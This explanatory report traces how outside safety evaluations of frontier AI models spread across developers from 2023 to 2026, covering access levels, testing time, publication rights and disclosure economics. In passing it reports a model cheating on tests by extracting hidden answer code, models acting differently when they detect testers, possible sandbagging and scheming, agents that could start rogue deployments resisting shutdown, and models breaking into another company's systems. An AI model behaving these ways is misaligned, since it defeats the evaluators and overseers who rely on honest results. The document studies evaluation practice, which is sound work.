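# How independent safety evaluations spread across competing AI developers

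## What an outside safety evaluation involves and what a developer decides

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves and whether it could cause serious harm. Developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general models of their time), run these evaluations on their own models. Some also let outside organisations, called evaluators, test a model or examine how the company handles its risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, gives the usual reason for doing so, which is that the pace and commercial pressure can leave a developer with blind spots even when its intentions are good.

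Much of this outside testing is voluntary. A developer decides whether to admit an evaluator, which version of the model to provide and for how long, what the evaluator may publish, and whether the findings can delay a launch. Two developers that both admit evaluators can differ almost completely on the other terms.

### Who the evaluators are

The field is small, and each evaluator specialises. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Most of its tests measure the difficulty of the software and research tasks an agent can finish. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether a model usefully helps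 someone trying to make or spread a dangerous pathogen.

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave and why, found that frontier models adapt to who the user appears to be (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. This is a problem for safety evaluation in general, because a model that detects a tester may respond differently than it would to ordinary users.

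Two government bodies also run outside safety evaluations. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025 in several security-related fields. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with developers and has evaluated models before release. In 2025 the US government refocused it on national security, including searching for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Both bodies also attack developers' safeguards to find weaknesses.

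### One evaluation, from contract to launch

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows the sequence well, because METR (2026) printed the terms along with the results.

An outside safety evaluation starts with an agreement. METR worked for OpenAI under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it has an unpaid agreement with Anthropic to assess only how a model affects AI research itself. An evaluation can cover less than the phrase "independently evaluated" suggests. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not try to judge the model's alignment (whether its aims match what people intend), and it did not check whether Anthropic complied with the thresholds in its own policies.

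Next the developer gives the evaluator access to a model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, both through an API, which let METR send queries to the models while they stayed on OpenAI's servers. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its agent software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Such answers help because test scores can be misleading, for instance if a model underperforms on purpose. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising METR's confidence in the results for the earlier GPT-5.

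METR then tested the model to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR could not measure this reliably because the model kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range where the tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

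METR treated none of these numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Part of the evidence that decided the outside evaluation therefore came from the company being evaluated. Other evaluations had similar results. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit. By September, for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a complement.

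The evaluator then drafts its findings and the developer reads them. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, as Lucas Sato of METR has mentioned, and published on 7 August. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text on GPT-5.6 Sol, as they had for METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. METR understood this informally as a check for confidential material and reports that it changed no conclusion because of it. But it also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that they should not take the exercise for "robust formal oversight". (Developers' rights to remove text come in several forms, some much narrower than this.)

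The developer usually publishes the findings in the system card, the document it issues with a new model, and the evaluator publishes a parallel post. Publication can lag by weeks. The observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, but METR published them on 9 November. By then, it had released a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

The developer decides what happens to the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 first gives the company's judgement that the model remains far from substituting for its researchers, then says that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Here the outside evidence supports a decision that the company makes. The published record of a favourable evaluation cannot show whether a contrary finding would have stopped the launch.

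### First, second and third parties, and tests as against audits

The usual terms for evaluations depend on who controls them. A developer that tests its own model performs a first-party evaluation. If it hires an outside firm and sets the terms, the evaluation is second-party. In a third-party evaluation, the developer neither owns nor directs the evaluator.

Real arrangements do not always fit neatly into these categories. Hurel and colleagues count any assessment by an organisation distinct from the developer as third-party, which would include one by a paid contractor following the developer's instructions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter test for evaluators who work inside companies: no ownership or governance by a developer, no other significant business with it, no reward that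 depends on the findings, and full editorial control. METR easily meets the financial conditions because it takes no payment from AI companies, although it does use free model access from them. Its arrangement with OpenAI does not give it full editorial control.

Testing a model shows what it does under given conditions, while auditing a company checks whether its claims and practices hold up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. This includes how the company protects its models from theft, uses unreleased models internally and makes safety decisions. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that would carry out or promote such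 audits, so they are not disinterested, but their argument for looking beyond the model is good. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release and that much of the risk depends on the controls around it, neither of which a test of the finished model covers.

A review of a company's written case falls between a test and an audit. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Late in 2026, developers also began to pilot embedded assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which six Apollo staff are to work within OpenAI for four months.

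Not everyone likes the word "audit". An accountant checks standard statements by settled methods, and AI safety evaluation has neither. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This seems right as a description of 2026, and it is compatible with the audit proposal, whose proponents call for standards and accreditation because the field lacks them.

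### How deep the access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed scheme for describing access. The scheme separates access to the model, information about it, and time, and combines the three into levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries and outputs, chain of thought, earlier versions, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
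| AL2, "grey-box" | AL1 plus log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's data | AL1 plus deployment settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal states and training signals | AL2 plus full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

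Each step down the table lets an evaluator catch things the previous step would miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, an evaluator who can only send queries will probably not see it in a few hundred. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word, can reveal the possibility directly. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that safety training has hidden but not removed. Internal states may show that a model is underperforming on purpose.

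The paper matches its access levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. It treats AL1 as the minimum, AL2 as the state of the art and already "clearly within reach", and AL3 as beyond anything developers had tried with outside evaluators on closed models by January 2026. It acknowledges that the Code can be read in other ways. In practice, evaluators have been given less time than the AL1 minimum of 20 business days. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025, and METR got API access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days a year later.

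The confusingly similar AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) grade how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the scale, place the best current practice at AAL-1 and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

### What a developer stands to lose and gain

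With an evaluator like METR that works unpaid, an outside evaluation uses up staff time more than money. Someone has to negotiate terms, prepare secure access and answer questions, and the people who can do this are busy. The evaluation also adds delay. METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out on 1 and 22 September 2026, so a full 20-business-day window would have been longer than the gap between two Anthropic models. A model may also change during the window, so the findings may describe a slightly different version from the one the company ships.

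Developers also worry about leaks. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk, from theft of a model to accounts that stay open after the work ends. With grey-box access, an evaluator could work out details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator that works for several rivals may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that most of these risks can be managed with measures other industries already use, such as time-limited accounts and on-site reading rooms.

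Such measures cannot remove the risk of a bad finding, because the purpose of an evaluation is to find problems. METR publicly reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. A bad finding can create legal problems as well as embarrassment. Once an evaluator has warned a developer in writing that a model does something dangerous, the developer would struggle to claim ignorance if harm followed, so a cautious lawyer may prefer not to have the model evaluated.

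But a developer can also learn from an outside evaluation, because outsiders bring different methods. If it hears of a dangerous ability before release, it can still add safeguards or wait. A more visible benefit is that the evaluation can give the developer credibility. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model's launch page, names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, in its second paragraph, before the performance details. Even an unflattering report can help. OpenAI willingly shared incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol that its monitoring had caught, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company would notice something worse.

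The last benefit is influence over future rules. METR prototyped an early form of safety policy that many developers later adopted, and it now advises the European AI Office on technical methods. The EU Code defines "best practice" partly by what developers already accept among themselves. A developer that works with evaluators early therefore helps set the minimum for later evaluations. By granting more access, it can also raise the minimum it must later meet. Charnock and colleagues, for example, class access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities as state of the art partly because developers have granted it before.

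### Five dimensions of adoption

Because of these choices, knowing whether a developer uses an evaluator is not enough to judge adoption. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Adoption has at least five dimensions: presence (whether there is an evaluator at all), access, time, freedom to publish, and consequence (what the findings can change). The last four make up the depth of adoption.

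Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release a new model and truthfully announce that an independent organisation tested it before release.

| Dimension | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | One evaluator | One evaluator |
| Access | Queries to the public version, with safety filters on | Versions without safety training, log-probabilities, fine-tuning, internal test reports, staff interviews |
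| Time | Five business days | Twenty-five business days |
| Freedom to publish | Alder's lawyers may cut any passage | Birch may remove only trade secrets and security details, and the evaluator may describe what is missing |
| Consequence | Findings arrive two days before a fixed launch date | The launch waits until Birch's board has answered the findings in writing |

Even an excellent evaluator might learn little about Alder's model beyond whether the filters stop obvious requests. If it did find something alarming, the public might not hear of it, and Alder would probably launch anyway. Improving only one row would not fix this. Another month of querying the public version would do little to expose a hidden backdoor, and evaluators could make little use of a full set of internal reports if they had only five days to read them.

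METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 falls between Alder's and Birch's. Its testers had ten business days. METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text, and Anthropic could edit in between. These details come from METR's notes on its own methods. The launch page names the evaluators, which shows only that an outside evaluation took place, and that is the one respect in which Alder and Birch are identical.

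## Which developers accepted outside evaluation from 2023 to August 2026

### The pilots of 2023

In the first half of 2023, ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. That December the team became a separate organisation and took the name METR.

After some people took these tests for audits, METR clarified that they were informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and that nobody should regard it as having audited either model. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the two companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. On the five dimensions, the pilots therefore had presence but very little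 depth. METR said it did not need to be an auditor to pursue its priority, which was to develop methods that a government, a company's own team or another outside body could use later.

### What developers said in 2024

The practice barely grew over the following year. A 2024 survey of the leading developers' public statements found one recent case of a developer giving an evaluator access before release, which was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing of a model with the UK AI Security Institute. METR seemed to have had no early access since Claude 2, although many people in AI safety assumed it had such access regularly. The model reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* fit this account. After GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, the next entry is GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI launched it.

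The survey did not count red-teaming, in which a company asks people with relevant expertise to look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed script. A red-teamer might spend about ten hours on a model, while an evaluator uses a set of tests that took thousands of hours to build. Developers did more red-teaming than evaluation. In February 2024, Google DeepMind gave paid outside groups several weeks of access to Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off the safety filters. Some groups worked full-time and others one to three days a week, and some built their own automated tests, so the two activities overlapped. The survey's first version missed this programme, although Google had described it in a technical report, so a gap in the survey may not mean that a developer refused outside evaluation.

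Developers mostly described practical difficulties with outside evaluation. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support from its own staff, but did not explain why. Someone who had worked on the collaboration said Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems at the time, which made it painful to keep a model running with proper access controls, and that both organisations were growing so fast that the contact people kept changing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, though the outlet may have quoted him out of context. According to a second-hand account, an employee of one developer said that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities.

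Engineering trouble should shrink once a company has an access system it can reuse for the next model. The complaint about slow evaluators is harder to answer because it concerns whether the company learns anything from them. None of these reasons is a refusal on principle. No company cited fear of a bad finding, but a company with that fear would have little reason to say so.

Promises from this period were also vague. Press reports and UK government releases said developers had committed to giving the UK institute access before release. These claims probably came from discussions at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which included no specific commitment. Company policies were still loosely worded two years later. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind include external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI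 works with third parties "when available and feasible". Under this wording, a developer could skip an outside evaluation without breaking its policy.

### How long evaluators had

The evidence is much better from late 2024, because developers and evaluators began publishing testing dates. miclchen compiled the disclosed periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model, and spot-checked the results. The table below combines that compilation with dates from METR and SecureBio.

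| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
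| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, with a first draft due on day 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

(The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days.) The list covers only models for which someone disclosed a period, so it may not represent the industry. Among these models, the periods peaked with GPT-5 and then fell back to roughly their 2024 level, although the models had become far more capable and so took more work to test. GPT-5's period also came closest to the 20 business days that the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. METR first got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch and three weeks before it sent its interim report.

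An evaluator can have less usable testing time than its access dates suggest. According to METR's published diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received an early checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 4 November 2025 and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the newer checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The published report uses results METR collected after the warning, except where it refers to the early checkpoint.

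Short notice can also prevent an evaluation altogether. Anthropic gave Apollo Research its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, for a launch on 5 February. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. A count of outside evaluations would record Apollo's as missing without showing that Anthropic had offered access.

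Government evaluators had little more time than the nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues cite the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as examples of unusually deep access, but the US center had one week each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The week for Opus 4.5 included two or three days of red-teaming.

### Deeper access, on about the same number of days

The work evaluators could do during those days changed more. SecureBio's two assessments for OpenAI in 2026 make a good comparison because they covered successive models about two months apart.

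SecureBio tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous biology questions before they reach the model, but the checkpoints still had their refusal training. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with them. On a set of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. A low score in such a test might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

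In June, OpenAI also supplied the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a task on evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The version meant for launch refused the task outright, while the version without refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. With only the access it had in April, SecureBio would have learned much less about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

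Publication terms may have varied even within one company. SecureBio writes its own public reports, and its stated practice is to let developers flag confidential business information for removal but not hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. METR needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers for its post on a model that both evaluators tested. If OpenAI's contract with SecureBio matches SecureBio's stated practice, the two evaluators had different publication rights for the same model, and the terms depended partly on what each had insisted on.

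The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a safety rating of AI companies, asked developers about such terms in a survey after July 2025. OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish without its approval only if they tested the model after release. It also disclosed that outside tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff, too late to prevent the kind of internal damage Apollo Research warns about.

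### Reviews of the developers' own arguments

From October 2025, METR also reviewed what developers wrote about risk, publishing two reviews that month. One covered OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It included METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. The other covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the company's work. METR reviewed another sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

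The most critical review appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had based part of its argument on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it discovered that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could create some of the same danger by greatly speeding up research, well before it fully automated it.

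METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. By then, METR had also run its own evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for three months without anyone reporting that it had automated a key field of research. This reassurance is somewhat awkward, since some of the evidence was available only because Anthropic had already released the model.

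The review ranks high on freedom to publish. METR published its criticism openly, along with an updated version that anticipated changes by Anthropic. This led to a better-argued report on a model already in use. Anthropic has also become somewhat more open about its redactions. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it promised to show the removed text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the removals were appropriate.

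### One assessment across four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI companies' own use of AI and was not tied to a product launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared a wide range of non-public information on how it used and monitored AI agents and how fast its models were improving.

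METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026, agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this means the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

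METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, as METR says, because OpenAI had the right to approve the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months before.

METR was unusually frank about what it gave up in return. Any company could withdraw without outsiders knowing until it approved its information for publication. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers only if it judged the change highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the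 main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Four companies finished the pilot, and the report is strong evidence that they took part. METR's terms allowed participants to leave silently, so outsiders can't tell whether any others started it. The report therefore can't show how many developers agreed to be evaluated in the pilot.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

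In March 2026 METR also carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks with access to internal systems, and tested some of the software the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration, which was separate from the four-company pilot. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR published an account on 26 March and used the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

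Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the pilot was small, with a single evaluator, a short stay and a narrow range of activity. Still, it took place before the summer's incidents and before the chief executives publicly promised to host evaluators, so at least one developer had tried the practice without that pressure. A second assessment, this time at OpenAI, lasted six days in July and August, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

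### The other American developers

Google DeepMind had used outside testers since its first Gemini models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google did not name the organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could query the model with the safety filters off, within volume limits, and the longest testing period was between three and five weeks, longer than OpenAI reported for GPT-5. The testers chose their own methods and Google paid them. Google's staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so outside readers get the company's account of them. In the 2026 METR pilot, a named evaluator tested Google's models and wrote its own public report.

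The contrast over time is sharpest for Meta. The Institute found no mention of external evaluation for Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model, but less than a year later Meta was sharing its most capable internal model with METR.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the Institute that it had commissioned outside tests. By its own account it gave the testers a version without safety training for more than five weeks, finished the tests before using the model widely inside the company, and let the testers publish after a review. These are among the most generous terms anyone reported. But xAI did not name the evaluators, and the survey answer is the Institute's only source for them. METR acknowledges free access and model use from xAI, yet its list of model reports contains no partnership with the company.

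The only firm fact about Amazon is that METR names it among five developers with which it has worked on pilot risk assessments. METR does not explain in its short statement what Amazon shared or when. Amazon is not among the four developers in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but this does not show that it used the silent exit, since its pilot may have been a separate exercise.

Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5 for OpenAI, although miclchen notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly an independent third party. This testing doesn't show whether Microsoft lets outsiders test the models it trains itself. The Institute's comparison omits Microsoft and Amazon.

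### The Chinese developers

METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen series, in three reports between February and June 2025. It marks all three "No company involvement", so they do not show that either developer accepted outside evaluation. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external evaluators for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Neither its comparison nor METR's list includes Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models.

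Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did answer the Institute's survey. It said it had worked on "general safety issues" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under the country's industry ministry. It also reported outside evaluations of scheming and cyberattack skill before wide internal use. According to Z.ai, evaluators had access to a version without safety training, had no query limits, and could publish without approval once the model was released. These terms are better than OpenAI's as described, but the description, as with xAI, is the company's own.

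### Refusal and missing evidence

A developer refuses outside evaluation when it turns down an evaluator that asked for access or had reason to expect it. The clearest case in this period involves Anthropic, one of the two developers with the longest record of outside testing. Claude Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test it beforehand. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and similar American organisations did get access. The newspaper also reported concern within the British government, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The refusal applied to one evaluator and one model, but it shows that past access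 did not entitle the institute to future access.

Nothing comparable is on record for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Microsoft. They may have refused evaluation, allowed it privately, or never been asked. Evaluators' secrecy adds to the uncertainty. METR shares its most sensitive information only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR, 2026). This includes which developer it is working with on an unreleased model, so most of its staff might not know about a current arrangement.

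### The developers side by side

The table gives the deepest terms supported by evidence up to August 2026. "Unknown" means evidence is missing and does not imply that a developer refused.

| Developer | Presence | Access | Time | Freedom to publish | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named evaluators since 2023 | Internal models, raw chain of thought, some monitoring systems | About a week per model; three weeks embedded | Own reports, after company review or redaction | METR expected changes to a risk report |
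| OpenAI | Named evaluators since 2023 | Internal models, versions without safeguards, raw chain of thought | One to three weeks per model; six days embedded | Own reports, some needing approval | Follow-up to METR's advice on gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed testers; METR in 2026 | Filters off; internal models for METR | Three to five weeks | Google wrote up testers' findings; no veto over METR's report | Unknown |
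| Meta | METR in 2026 | Internal models, raw chain of thought | Unknown | No veto over METR's report | Unknown |
| xAI (own account) | Unnamed testers | Version without safety training | More than five weeks | After company review | Unknown |
| Z.ai (own account) | Chinese state-linked body | Version without safety training | Unknown | No approval needed after release | Unknown |
| Amazon | Pilot with METR | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
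| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Unknown; METR tested released models without them | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Outside evaluation spread from two developers in 2023 to at least four with a named independent evaluator by early 2026, but its depth followed no clear pattern. Google gave its testers more time than Anthropic gave the UK institute but told the public less about what they found. At OpenAI and Anthropic, testers' access deepened a great deal while the time they had to test a new model hardly changed, perhaps because longer testing delays a launch and giving testers a better version of the model usually does not. The last column of the table has the fewest entries. In its system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and, later, Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion.

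Several explanations fit this pattern equally well. OpenAI and Anthropic may care more about outside scrutiny, or they may publish longer documents that contain more evidence of it. Evaluators may also partly decide which developers they work with. METR, an American nonprofit with a small staff, has worked with both companies since 2023, and every partnership on its list of model reports is with one of them. Its capacity was also growing, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026.

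The effect of nationality is just as hard to isolate. DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, but they also publish the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test those models after release without asking. Meta also published the weights of Llama 4 and had no outside evaluation on record for it, which would support open weights as the explanation. But OpenAI sought outside review for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and Z.ai reports outside testing although it also publishes weights. With so few developers, one or two such cases are enough to cast doubt on either explanation.

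Between 2025 and early 2026, Meta went from having no known evaluator to sharing an internal model. Because this change happened within one company, it looks like the best chance to identify what leads a developer to accept outside evaluation, but several possible causes overlapped. In those months, METR began offering a pilot that let developers withdraw silently, three of Meta's rivals joined the same pilot, the EU's Code came into being, and models became much more capable. Any of these could have persuaded Meta.

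## When a developer gains by showing its results

A developer might let evaluators publish their findings simply because it expects this to win customers. Since around 1980, economists have asked when a seller who knows its product's quality will disclose it voluntarily. Their best-known answer is unravelling. The best firm discloses its quality to stand out. Buyers then think less of the firms that stay silent, so the next-best firm discloses too, to avoid being grouped with the worst. If AI safety worked this way, outside evaluation would spread through the industry largely by itself.

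### Why buyers distrust silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Each box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can be vague about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would earn more by promising at least seven. A box with no label is probably empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number. This holds even for a monopolist, because the pressure comes from the buyer's suspicion.

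Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. His model also fits a regulated company trying to persuade its regulator. Milgrom acknowledged the strong assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In that case, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one reported.

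If a launch announcement says only that an independent organisation tested the model, a customer who reasoned as Grossman describes would assume the weakest test that fits the words, such as Alder's five days of querying the public version. In the same way, a buyer would take a label promising "at least six apples" to mean exactly six. Birch gave its evaluator far more, so it would have a good reason to publish its terms.

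### Four developers and the cost of going first

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that disclosure is free, but an outside evaluation takes staff time, can delay a launch and may turn up something embarrassing. When disclosure has a cost, a firm discloses only if its quality minus that cost exceeds the quality that buyers assume in firms that don't disclose. As a result, only firms above some threshold of quality disclose, a finding that Dranove and Jin (2010) credit to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982) in their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

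Suppose four developers have safety quality of 20, 50, 70 and 90. Customers know these numbers but not which developer has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If a developer doesn't show its results, customers expect its quality to be the average of all the developers that don't show theirs.

| Developers that have disclosed | Quality customers assume in a silent developer |
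|---|---|
| None | 57.5 |
| 90 | 46.7 |
| 90 and 70 | 35 |
| 90, 70 and 50 | 20 |

Suppose customers know that four developers scored 90, 70, 50 and 20, but not which developer got which score. They assume the average for any developer that doesn't disclose. If disclosure is free, the developers with 90 and 70 disclose, because their scores beat the starting average of 57.5. Customers then assume 35 for the other two, so the developer with 50 discloses as well. That leaves only the developer with 20, and customers can infer its score even if it doesn't disclose.

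Now, if disclosure costs 20, the best developer keeps 70 by disclosing, which is more than the 57.5 it would get by staying silent, so it discloses. The developer with quality 70 would keep only 50, so at first it stays silent. Once the best developer has disclosed, customers assume a silent developer has quality 46.7, and the developer with quality 70 discloses too. The assumed quality then falls to 35. The developer with quality 50 would keep only 30 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the process stops.

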